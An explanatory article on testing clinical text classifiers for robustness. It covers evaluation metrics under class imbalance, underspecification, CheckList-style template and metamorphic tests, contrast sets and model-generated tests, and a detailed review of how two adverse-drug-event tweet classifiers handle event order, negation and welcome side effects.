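# Robustness of clinical text classifiers to templated and perturbed inputs

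## What does a clinical text classifier do, and what can its test score hide?

A clinical text classifier is a model that assigns a category to medical text, such as a hospital note, a drug-safety report or a patient's forum post. Developers usually judge it by its score on labelled examples that they kept out of training. A model can score well on these examples without being robust. A robust classifier gives the same answer when the wording changes but the medical meaning does not, and a different answer when the meaning changes, for instance when a patient denies a symptom instead of reporting it.

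### Three uses

An adverse drug event (ADE) is harm to a patient associated with taking a drug. Monitoring medicines for harmful effects, especially after they reach the market, is called pharmacovigilance. Official channels receive reports of only some ADEs, so researchers also look for them on social media (MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*). A classifier labels each post "ADE" or "no ADE", and researchers then analyze the flagged posts more closely. Hospitals have a similar need because doctors record most ADEs in free text that nobody has time to search by hand. For that reason, Murphy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models on intensive-care notes in *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents*.

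Classifiers can also use hospital notes to predict what will happen to a patient. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced NYUTron, which uses notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York to estimate, among other things, whether a patient will die during the stay or return within 30 days of discharge. The labels come from old notes for which the patient's outcome is already known. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach with Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters whose training data includes clinical text.

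The third use is sorting patients' messages to their doctors so that staff see the urgent ones early. Most earlier systems assigned fixed labels such as "urgent" and "non-urgent". In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) argue that what clinicians consider urgent varies with their specialty, experience and region, so labels from one clinic may not suit another. Their models instead compare two messages at a time. The objection also applies to classifiers outside triage, because any test score measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels.

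### Fine-tuning and prompting

Many clinical text classifiers are encoder models, the family that includes BERT. An encoder first trains on a large body of unlabelled text, learning to fill in words that have been blanked out. For NYUTron, that text was 7.25 million clinical notes. The developer then adds a small layer that turns the encoder's numerical summary of a text into one score per category, and fine-tunes the model by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Encoders tend to accept only short texts. BioClinical BERT, a popular one for clinical text, takes 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, compared with 128,000 for the general-purpose Llama 3.1, according to *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025).

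A large language model (LLM) generates text, and it classifies by answering a prompt. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was an assistant sorting notes from patients and should answer yes if a message was medically urgent and no otherwise. A prompt is "zero-shot" if it contains no labelled examples and "few-shot" if it contains a few. Neither kind changes the model's weights. Developers can also fine-tune LLMs. Shifa and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 97.5% accuracy on urgency, higher than two medical encoders, though the whole data set had only 280 messages.

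### Precision, recall and F1

The examples kept back from training form the held-out test set. Usually the developer splits one labelled collection at random. MacPhail and colleagues had 28,468 posts and used 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the test. On a yes-or-no task every prediction is then a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP, a false alarm), a false negative (FN, a miss) or a true negative (TN), and the usual scores follow from the four counts:

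- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are real
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the model flags, which clinicians call sensitivity
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, and it ignores true negatives. This matters because the category of interest in medicine is usually rare, which is called class imbalance. In MacPhail and colleagues' collection, 8.75% of posts report an ADE. In the hospital data used in *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), about 13% of cases end in death in hospital and about 4% in readmission within 30 days, so a program that predicted "no readmission" for everybody would be about 96% accurate.

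Raw counts from a study of patient messages show how much the scores can differ. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians label 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physicians found a hazard, such as a cardiac or obstetric danger, in 165 messages. Below are three of the study's tools and an imaginary one that never flags anything.

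| Tool | Hazards found (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 91.8% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 3 | 10 | 91.4% | 0.231 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 53 | 252 | 81.8% | 0.174 | 0.321 | 0.226 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 160 | 1,665 | 16.5% | 0.088 | 0.970 | 0.161 |

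Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 162 of 165 hazards despite being prompted to err toward escalation, but its accuracy still looks respectable. The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, found nearly every hazard by flagging nine in ten messages. GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 than the logistic regression, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and in medicine a miss often does more harm than a false alarm. Murphy and colleagues therefore also used F2, which gives recall more weight: F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall). On the counts above, F2 is 0.32 for the logistic regression and 0.27 for GPT-5.5, which reverses their ranking.

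When there are several categories, F1 can be averaged in two ways. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the predictions, so the common categories dominate it. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the scores for each category, which makes failure on a rare category easier to see. But if a model fails on one kind of sentence within a category, all these scores combine that failure with the rest of its results.

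### Why the test set resembles the training set

A random split gives the training and test data the same sources, period and annotators. If a wording pattern happens to correlate with a label in the training data, it also does so in the test data, and a model that has learned the pattern gets a higher test score by using it.

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language in Clinical Notes* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), for example, clinicians labelled short stretches of notes as stigmatising, privileging or neutral towards the patient. In obstetric notes from Mount Sinai in New York, every stretch containing the word "angry" was labelled stigmatising, so a model could get those cases right by learning that one word. The labels for other words depended on context. "Difficult" was neutral in the obstetric notes when it described a difficult extraction,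 but stigmatising in notes from a Boston hospital when it described a patient as a "difficult historian". GatorTron, a fine-tuned encoder, scored an F1 of 0.957 on held-out Mount Sinai notes and 0.660 on the Boston notes. Landi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to specialty, but their design can't really settle that, because the Boston notes came from both different specialties and a different hospital.

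A classifier's score can drop just because time has passed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured NYUTron's readmission predictions by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient who was readmitted above one who was not. The area was 84.1% on notes drawn at random from the training period and 80.2% on notes written later.

The same consideration applies to comparisons between fine-tuning and prompting, which fine-tuning usually wins on held-out data. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four general benchmarks, including film reviews. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), the small encoder DistilBERT reached a macro F1 of 0.810 at sorting patient messages into three levels of urgency, against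 0.295 for a zero-shot Qwen model. But the test messages were synthetic, like the training messages, so some of DistilBERT's lead presumably comes from familiarity with their style, which Qwen had no chance to acquire. The results from Landi and colleagues fit this explanation. GatorTron led the best prompted LLM by 0.957 to 0.870 on the Mount Sinai notes, but by only 0.660 to 0.618 on the Boston notes, with overlapping margins of error.

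### Equal scores, different rules

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a pattern that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. A model that maximises its score can't avoid some shortcuts. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried real information about the label, so ignoring it would have lowered the model's score.

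D'Amour and colleagues study a different failure, in which nothing forces the model to take the shortcut. Let R(f) be the average error of a model f on data like its training data. Training searches for an f with low R(f), and developers use the held-out set to check that R(f) is low. Often many different models reach nearly the same low value. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of them. Some may have learned the intended rule and others a shortcut, and a developer who looks only at R(f) gets one or the other by chance. Which one they get can depend on something as small as the random seed, which sets the model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

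*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an earlier example. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on one data set to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the examples. On held-out data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A model at 0% accepts every such pair, as it would if it had learned that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. The same error is possible with drug reports, because "the rash came before the tablets" and "the tablets came before the rash" contain the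 same words, but only the second could describe an ADE.

Choosing the model with the best held-out score would help a little with misspelled text and hardly at all with text that has a distracting negation added. D'Amour and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment, fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained BERTs 20 times, and compared the models' ranking on ordinary data with their ranking on altered data. The rank correlation (1 would mean the same order) was 0.40 to 0.43 for misspellings and 0.09 to 0.17 for added negation.

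In their hospital example, fifteen models predicted kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients and scored similarly on ordinary test data. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts for different models. In two models that differed only in random seed, the changes reversed decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records.

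The BERT experiment used general English, and the kidney experiment used coded records with the free text removed, so neither tested clinical text directly. Still, most clinical encoders are BERT models with further training, and medical vocabulary is unlikely to remove the problem. The experiments are weaker evidence about prompted LLMs, because a developer who only writes a prompt does no training whose outcome could vary.

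### How much a rare failure costs

Held-out scores fail to distinguish good rules from shortcuts partly because the two rarely give different answers on test sentences. If two models disagree on only a share s of the test set, their accuracies can differ by at most s.

Some tweets deny a reaction, as in "no nausea on this drug so far". MacPhail and colleagues had annotators check 1,000 random tweets from their data for the kinds of statement they meant to test, and only one contained a negation. At that rate, a held-out set of 5,694 tweets, a fifth of the collection, would contain about six. About 498 of the 5,694 would report an ADE. One of their models had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.676, which on this set works out to about 337 true positives, 161 false negatives, 131 false positives and 5,065 true negatives, for an accuracy of 94.9% and an F1 of 0.698.

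Suppose that the six tweets all deny a reaction and that the model correctly classifies them as negative. If it got all six wrong instead, false alarms would rise from 131 to 137, accuracy would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, and F1 would fall from 0.698 to 0.693. If the six were real reactions that the model missed, F1 would still fall by only about 0.008. With 498 positive tweets, chance alone puts a margin of roughly four percentage points either way on recall. A model that misreads every denial in the test set could therefore easily outscore one that reads them all correctly.

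A rate estimated from one case in 1,000 is unreliable, and the true rate could be five times higher. The test set would then contain about 30 such tweets, and failing on all of them would lower F1 by about two points, which is still within the noise. MacPhail and colleagues had also added 246 artificially negated tweets to their collection. A random fifth of the data would contain about 49 of those, and failing on all of them would lower F1 by a little over three points. Even then, the score would not show why it had dropped.

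Collecting more data is slow. Measuring a failure rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant cases. At a rate of one per 1,000 tweets, annotators would have to read about 385,000 tweets to find them. Writing test sentences deliberately takes far less work, and behavioural testing methods such as CheckList are based on this approach.

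## How are templates and perturbations turned into tests?

CheckList is a method for testing a language model one ability at a time, with software for writing the tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) based it on two older ideas from software engineering.

### Black-box and metamorphic testing

Black-box testing checks a program's output for a given input without looking at how the program works inside. This suits language models because the tester doesn't need access to the weights or training data. A tester can send the same sentences to a hospital's own encoder and to a commercial model behind a paid interface and compare the results.

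Metamorphic testing is a way to test a program when nobody knows the correct output, which is often the case. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being any source of correct answers. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 report, which is online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester takes an input that the program has apparently handled correctly, builds a new input from it, and checks whether the two outputs are consistent. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester who can't calculate x² still knows that (−x)² must equal it. If the program returns different values, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

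Cho and colleagues write such a rule as an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, R_in is a relation between two inputs, and R_out is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For a text classifier, R_in could be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_out could be "the two labels are the same". This is useful in medicine because hospitals have plenty of notes, but labelling them takes clinicians' time.

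### The matrix of capabilities and test types

A tester using CheckList fills in a table in which each row is a capability, an ability that the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They expect testers to add others for their own field. MacPhail and colleagues, for instance, added beneficial effects, side effects that the patient welcomes, such as weight loss in someone who wanted it.

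Each column is a type of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple labelled cases that check one specific behaviour. A case fails if the model's label differs from the correct one.
- An **invariance test** changes a text in a way that should leave the prediction alone, such as swapping one person's name for another. A case fails if the prediction changes.
- A **directional expectation test** changes a text in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or to a known label. A case fails if the prediction does something else.

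Minimum functionality tests need labels. A tester who writes the sentences from a template can label them all at once. Invariance and directional tests can run on unlabelled text because they compare two predictions with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on unlabelled tweets to airlines.

Here is part of such a table for an ADE classifier. Some cells stay empty, as they do in Ribeiro and colleagues' own tables.

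| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux": no ADE | Change "without nausea" to "with no nausea" | Change "I had" to "I never had": label becomes no ADE |
| Order of events | "Before taking cymbalta, I experienced insomnia": no ADE | Move the "after" clause to the end of the sentence | Change "after" to "before": label becomes no ADE |
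| Drug names | | Swap one drug for another | |
| Typing errors | | Swap two neighbouring letters | |

Most models output a probability as well as a label, and tiny movements in it mean little, so testers usually allow a tolerance. In Ribeiro and colleagues' invariance tests, a case failed only if the label changed and the probability also moved by more than 0.1. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write the tolerance as ε. If x′ is the changed version of record x and f is the predicted risk, their two kinds of rule are:

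- directional: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε, with ε = 0.01
- invariance: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε, with ε = 0.05

Their models read numerical patient records instead of text, but the same formulas apply to text classifiers. Wu and colleagues base most of their rules on a published clinical source. One rule, drawn from sepsis guidelines, is that the predicted risk of death should not fall when a patient's blood lactate rises above 4 mmol/L. Fewer such guidelines exist for text classifiers, so testers usually take the expected result from the data set's annotation rules or from their own judgement.

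### What CheckList found in 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues first applied the method to sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. In November 2019 they tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's service failed 76.4% of cases built from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", which produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Google's service failed 90.4% of cases and the other two failed all of them. The services failed invariance tests less often. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed 5.6% to 10.4% of predictions, depending on the service, and swapping one place name for another changed 7.0% to 20.8%.

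They also tested a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, which was 91.5% accurate on the held-out sentences that contained a negation but failed 84.8% of the test cases with the negation at the end. A model can therefore do well on held-out negated sentences and still have this problem, presumably because most negations in film reviews are of kinds that it handles well. All these systems are seven years old, so their failure rates don't indicate how current models perform.

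Two user studies tested whether other people could find failures this way. In one, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service came up with roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 in a session of about five hours. They found many faults they hadn't known about, even though they already had test sets for negation and other problems.

In the other study, a controlled comparison, eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group worked unaided, another received the list of capabilities, and a third received both the list and the template software.

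| | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs found per person | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

"Bugs" here are failures that participants rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Participants with the full kit found almost three times as many bugs as those working unaided, but those given only the list of capabilities achieved most of that gain. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to establish with groups of six. Deciding what to test seems to have mattered more than producing many cases.

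### A small medical suite

The template "After taking {drug}, I had {ade}" has two slots. MacPhail and colleagues filled slots like these with 5 drug names and 15 ADEs taken from patients' forum posts about psychiatric medicines. The names were zoloft, cymbalta and three variants of one name (effexor, Effexor XR and effexorxr). The ADEs kept the patients' own wording and spelling, for example "acid reflux", "VERY vivid dreams" and "excellerated heart rate". Combining every name with every ADE gives 5 × 15 = 75 sentences, all labelled "ADE".

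A hypothetical, crude classifier can illustrate how the failure rates arise. It gives a sentence an ADE score of 0.9 if it recognises both a drug name and a symptom, and 0.1 otherwise. It ignores all other words and labels any sentence scoring above 0.5 "ADE". Suppose it recognises four of the five drug names, but not "effexorxr", a spelling that never occurs in MacPhail and colleagues' training data, and 12 of the 15 symptoms, but not "excellerated heart rate", "Dialated pupils" or "Incredible sweet tooth".

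On the minimum functionality test, the classifier gets 4 × 12 = 48 of the 75 sentences right, for a failure rate of 27/75 = 36%.

The invariance test replaces the drug name in the 15 sentences about zoloft with each of the other four names, which gives 60 pairs. The label changes only if the new name is "effexorxr" and the classifier recognises the symptom. That happens in 12 pairs, so the failure rate is 12/60 = 20%. The sentences with unrecognised symptoms all pass because the classifier mislabels them both before and after the swap.

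**Directional test.** Change "I had" to "I never had" in all 75 sentences. The classifier ignores the word "never", so none of its scores move. Whether this counts as failure depends on how the tester phrases the expectation:

| Expectation after adding the denial | Failures (of 75) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ADE score does not rise by more than 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| The label is "no ADE" | 48 | 64% |
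| The ADE score falls by more than 0.1 | 75 | 100% |

Many directional tests use the lenient form in the first row. When Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame" to a tweet, a case failed only if the sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. That is reasonable for a tweet that was already hostile, but too weak for a denial, because a model that can't read negation at all would pass. The middle row is probably the best choice for denials, since a denied reaction has a definite correct label. A failure rate for a directional test is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which expectation they used.

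### Failure rate, flip rate and worst-case instability

The failure rate is the share of cases that break the stated expectation:

failure rate = failures / cases

In an invariance or directional test, a case is a pair of texts, or sometimes a larger group.

Two further measures describe what happens when one text has several rewordings. Let p be the original text, V(p) the set of its rewordings, and f(p) the model's label. The flip rate is the share of rewordings that change the label:

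flip rate(p) = (number of p′ in V(p) with f(p′) ≠ f(p)) / |V(p)|

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, call this quantity "meaning-preserving variation sensitivity" and average it over many texts. Computing it does not require correct labels.

Worst-case instability does require them. Let s(q) be 1 if the model labels text q correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

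instability(p) = max s(q) − min s(q), taken over p and all its rewordings

A text scores 1 if the model is right on some wordings of it and wrong on others, and 0 if the model is right on all of them or wrong on all of them. The average score over a set of texts is the share of texts for which rewording can change whether the answer is correct.

The two measures can differ widely. In the drug-name example, each of the 15 zoloft sentences has four variants. For the 12 recognised symptoms, one of the four variants flips the label, and for the other three symptoms none does, so the average flip rate is 20%. But the average worst-case instability is 80%, because 12 of the 15 sentences have at least one variant that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

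Worst-case instability also grows with the number of rewordings. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, the chance of at least one such change would be 14% with three rewordings and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten. Real rewordings aren't independent, but worst-case instability still grows as more are added, so worst-case figures from studies with different numbers of rewordings aren't comparable.

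With more than two possible answers, the measures can also disagree because a change from one wrong answer to another raises the flip rate but leaves worst-case instability at 0. Alkaeed and colleagues tested models on medical exam questions with five options, so this could happen often. They also measured the average change in the model's confidence, which can reveal a shift too small to alter the answer.

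### Why each capability needs both labels

All 75 sentences in the worked example's first test have the label "ADE". A program that labeled every input "ADE" would pass all of them. It would also pass every invariance test, because its output never changes.

That program fails on the 75 added denials, but a classifier could still pass if it labels a sentence "no ADE" whenever it contains a word like "not", "never" or "without", and "ADE" otherwise. It would label all 150 sentences correctly without working out what the negation applies to. MacPhail and colleagues therefore included sentences in which something other than the reaction is negated, such as "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia". The correct label is "ADE", but this classifier would choose "no ADE". So each capability needs examples of both labels among sentences that share the feature under test.

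Testers should also report the failure rate for each label separately. On a balanced set, a program that always answers "ADE" fails 50% of cases overall, which could be mistaken for a partial grasp of the task. Split by label, its failure rates are 0% for ADE cases and 100% for the others. Both models came close to this in MacPhail and colleagues' beneficial-effect test, answering "ADE" in 96% of cases although half had the other label.

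Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, saw the same problem while trying to repair a model. Their sentiment classifier was labelling neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. They fine-tuned it on correctly labelled examples, but it then often answered "neutral" to anything about immigration, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". A test made up only of neutral statements would have missed this new error.

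Invariance tests have a related weakness, which is that a model can pass them by being consistently wrong. To measure how much this matters, Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on labelled data, using GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four general language tasks. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of cases on average. In about 27% of cases, the answer to the original text was wrong but the test passed. In about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the test failed, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In about 11% of cases, the test failed although the original answer was right, and checking the labels alone would have missed these failures. Some of them were false alarms. When the researchers inspected a sample of all the failures by hand, 62% were genuine.

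### Four ways to produce the cases

Testers can write templates, edit real text automatically, have experts edit it by hand, or have a language model propose new cases.

| Method | Where the correct label comes from | Human work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | The template | Writing sentence patterns and word lists | Few sentence patterns |
| Automatic edits to real text | Invariance tests need none | Writing the editing rule or prompt | Edits that reliably change the label are hard to automate |
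| Contrast sets | An expert | Usually 1 to 3 minutes per case | Small sets |
| Model-generated tests | A user who accepts or rejects proposals | Reviewing a short list | The search favours failures, so the count is not a rate |

**Templates** give the tester the most control. MacPhail and colleagues chose them over model-generated tests because they already knew which capabilities they wanted to examine. But a large number of cases can come from a few sentence patterns. Their negation test has 825 denials, 75 from each of 11 patterns, so a model that misreads one pattern may well fail most of its 75 cases. CheckList's software can use a language model to suggest words for a slot, which varies the words but not the sentence pattern. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them into positive and negative lists.

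**Automatic edits** start from text that someone wrote, so they keep its length and untidiness. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36. They used ordinary code for simple edits, such as typing errors, and an LLM for harder ones, such as paraphrases. In medicine, Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword exam questions in ten ways, including expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones and reordering the sentence. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also puts clinical terms into everyday language, changing "scleral icterus" to "the whites of my eyes look yellow". It also tests invariance by changing the patient's gender, age and urban or rural residence in 40 cases. The new age stays within the same clinical risk band, because a larger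 change could rightly alter the model's answer.

**Contrast sets** cover changes that automatic editing handles badly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that the people who built a data set make small changes to items in its test set, usually so that the correct label changes. One of their examples changes "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", reversing the order of two events. They argue that software can't make such edits reliably, because it would already need to be able to do the task to know which small edits change the label.

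Gardner and colleagues measure the result by contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. On a data set about the order of events, a specialised model scored 73.2% on the original test and 63.3% on the edited items, with a consistency of 40.6%. On film reviews, BERT's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. People found the edited reviews hardly more difficult, and their accuracy went from 94.3% to 93.9%. Editing 1,000 cases at one to three minutes each takes about 17 to 50 hours. Clinical text would probably take longer, because the editor has to know whether a change matters medically. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model has not learned the right distinction but can't show that it has, because no set covers every possible edit. The other three methods have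 the same limitation.

**Model-generated tests** became more common after Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced AdaTest. The user starts with a few test sentences on one topic. The software puts several of them, typically seven, into a prompt for GPT-3 and collects 25 to 150 new sentences. It runs these through the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model does. The user reviews the top few and discards the invalid ones, and the rest go into the next prompt. With each round, the new sentences get closer to the model's weak points. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial classifier gave a positive score of 0. After a few steps, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which scored 0.94.

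Ten experts who used both AdaTest and CheckList found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In a separate study, 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by typing in their own sentences. The experts also found failures on topics where the earlier CheckList templates had revealed almost none. The classifier got "I really liked this place" right but "I really like this place" wrong, an error that a template with a fixed verb tense could easily miss.

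Researchers disagree about whether the model under test should influence the choice of cases. Gardner and colleagues deliberately exclude it so that the cases do not reflect one model's quirks. Ribeiro and Lundberg have some evidence that cases chosen using one model also expose failures in another. When they ran tests developed against Microsoft's classifier on Google's, they found failures immediately in most topics, though the immigration topic needed another round of proposals. Each approach seems right for a different purpose. A developer who wants to find faults in one model should search for cases that it gets wrong. Somebody comparing two ADE classifiers should not use tests tuned against one of them, because that model would look worse than it is. The number of failures found by searching also does not indicate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

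Who reviews the proposals also matters. Ribeiro and Lundberg had people write harmless political statements that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged, both for their own side and for the other. Independent raters from the side represented accepted the statements about half as often when the writer was from the other side. Developers who invent patients' messages may have the same problem.

Later tools still use a human reviewer but divide the work differently. AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), suggests new topics separately from new sentences and lets the user answer "Not sure" when judging an output. *AdaT²* (2026) adapts existing tests for customer-service agents in areas like banking and air travel. Its evaluation measures how many of the generated tests are valid and how many deliberately planted faults they detect. Planting faults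 is a good way to check a test suite because the right result is known in advance.

Wu and colleagues tried this with a clinical model. They reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading, so that 130 became −130, and retrained their models. The area under the curve, the usual score, changed by at most 0.007, so it barely reflected the fault. Their test suite also filtered out physiologically impossible values, which removed all 61 test patients before the blood pressure test could run. They count the sudden lack of usable cases as a warning, but their software recorded a violation rate of 0%, which anyone who didn't check the number of cases would have read as a pass.

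## Which statements do adverse drug event models misread?

MacPhail and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders to find tweets that report an adverse drug event. Their F1 scores on held-out tweets were nearly identical, at 0.698 and 0.700. The models differed much more on short sentences about when a symptom began or what a negative word applied to. Both failed almost completely on statements about side effects that the patient was glad to have.

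### Two models with the same score

Most of the tweets come from Social Media Mining for Health (SMM4H), a yearly workshop that runs competitions on shared data. MacPhail and colleagues merged 17,426 tweets from the 2021 competition with 14,880 from 2017 and added 246 that annotators had rewritten to deny an adverse drug event (ADE). Removing 4,084 duplicates left 28,468 tweets. In both competitions, the annotators' definition of an ADE excluded beneficial effects, which matters for one of the tests below.

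MacPhail and colleagues compared two models to see whether medical knowledge makes a model more robust. BioRedditBERT had already been trained on biomedical papers and 800,000 posts from health forums on Reddit, while XLM-RoBERTa is a general multilingual encoder with no medical specialisation. Because few tweets report an adverse drug event (ADE), they showed both models the ADE tweets more often during fine-tuning.

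They then wrote 99 basic templates, with 1,505 variations in wording, to test four capabilities: the order of events, ADEs in cheerful posts, beneficial effects and negation. Using every variation would have produced too many sentences, so for most tests they drew one variation of each basic template at random. Filling the slots gave 11,265 cases, of which 6,645 report an ADE and 4,620 do not. All are minimum functionality tests. The templates are short and in the first person to imitate tweets, but they contain no usernames, hashtags or deliberate misspellings.

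The table gives the share of cases that each model labelled correctly. A range covers several results that MacPhail and colleagues report together.

| Kind of statement | Correct label | Cases | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets reporting an ADE | ADE | about 498 | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Symptom after drug, no times given | ADE | 900 | 48% | 25% |
| Symptom after drug, one time given | ADE | 1,050 | 90% | 80% |
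| Symptom after drug, two times given | ADE | 1,575 | 25–48% | 25–48% |
| Mild ADE in a cheerful post | ADE | 2,700 | 72% | 68% |
| Side effect the patient dislikes | ADE | 120 | nearly all | nearly all |
| ADE next to an unrelated negation | ADE | 300 | 60% | 41% |
| Held-out tweets without an ADE | no ADE | about 5,196 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Symptom before drug, all three wordings | no ADE | 3,675 | 54–78% | 62–74% |
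| Side effect the patient welcomes | no ADE | 120 | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Denied ADE | no ADE | 825 | 92% | 94% |

Each row should be compared with the held-out row for the same label. A pass rate of 60% is a little below normal for sentences that report an ADE, since the models miss about a third of real ADE tweets, but it would be very poor for sentences without an ADE.

### Side effects that patients welcome

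The beneficial-effect test uses three pairs of effects that can be good or bad depending on the patient: weight loss and weight gain, sleepiness and a reduced need for sleep, and smaller and larger appetite. In half of the 240 cases the patient is pleased, for instance about losing weight on Effexor XR "because I was trying to lose weight anyway". In the other half the patient complains, for example, "It's a problem because I am already underweight." BioRedditBERT correctly classified 9 of the 120 welcome effects as not adverse, and XLM-RoBERTa 7.

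Both models got nearly all the complaints right, but this means little because they answered "ADE" in 96% of all 240 cases. A program that gave that answer at random 96% of the time would get about 96% of the complaints and 4% of the welcome effects right. The published figures imply that BioRedditBERT got about 99% of the complaints and 7.5% of the welcome effects right, and XLM-RoBERTa about 98% and 5.8%. Overall, they got roughly 53% and 52% of the cases right, compared with 50% by chance. Even this small improvement over chance may not show that the models can tell complaints from welcome effects, because every complaint in the test contains the word "problem", which a model could have used as a cue.

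MacPhail and colleagues suggest that the training data held too few beneficial effects, or that the models ignore the context that distinguishes them from ADEs. Both explanations are plausible. The annotators checked 1,000 random tweets and found one beneficial effect. At that rate, the training split of about 19,900 tweets would contain about 20, compared with about 1,700 tweets that report an ADE. A model could learn to label any mention of a drug with a familiar side effect as an ADE and rarely be penalized for it in training.

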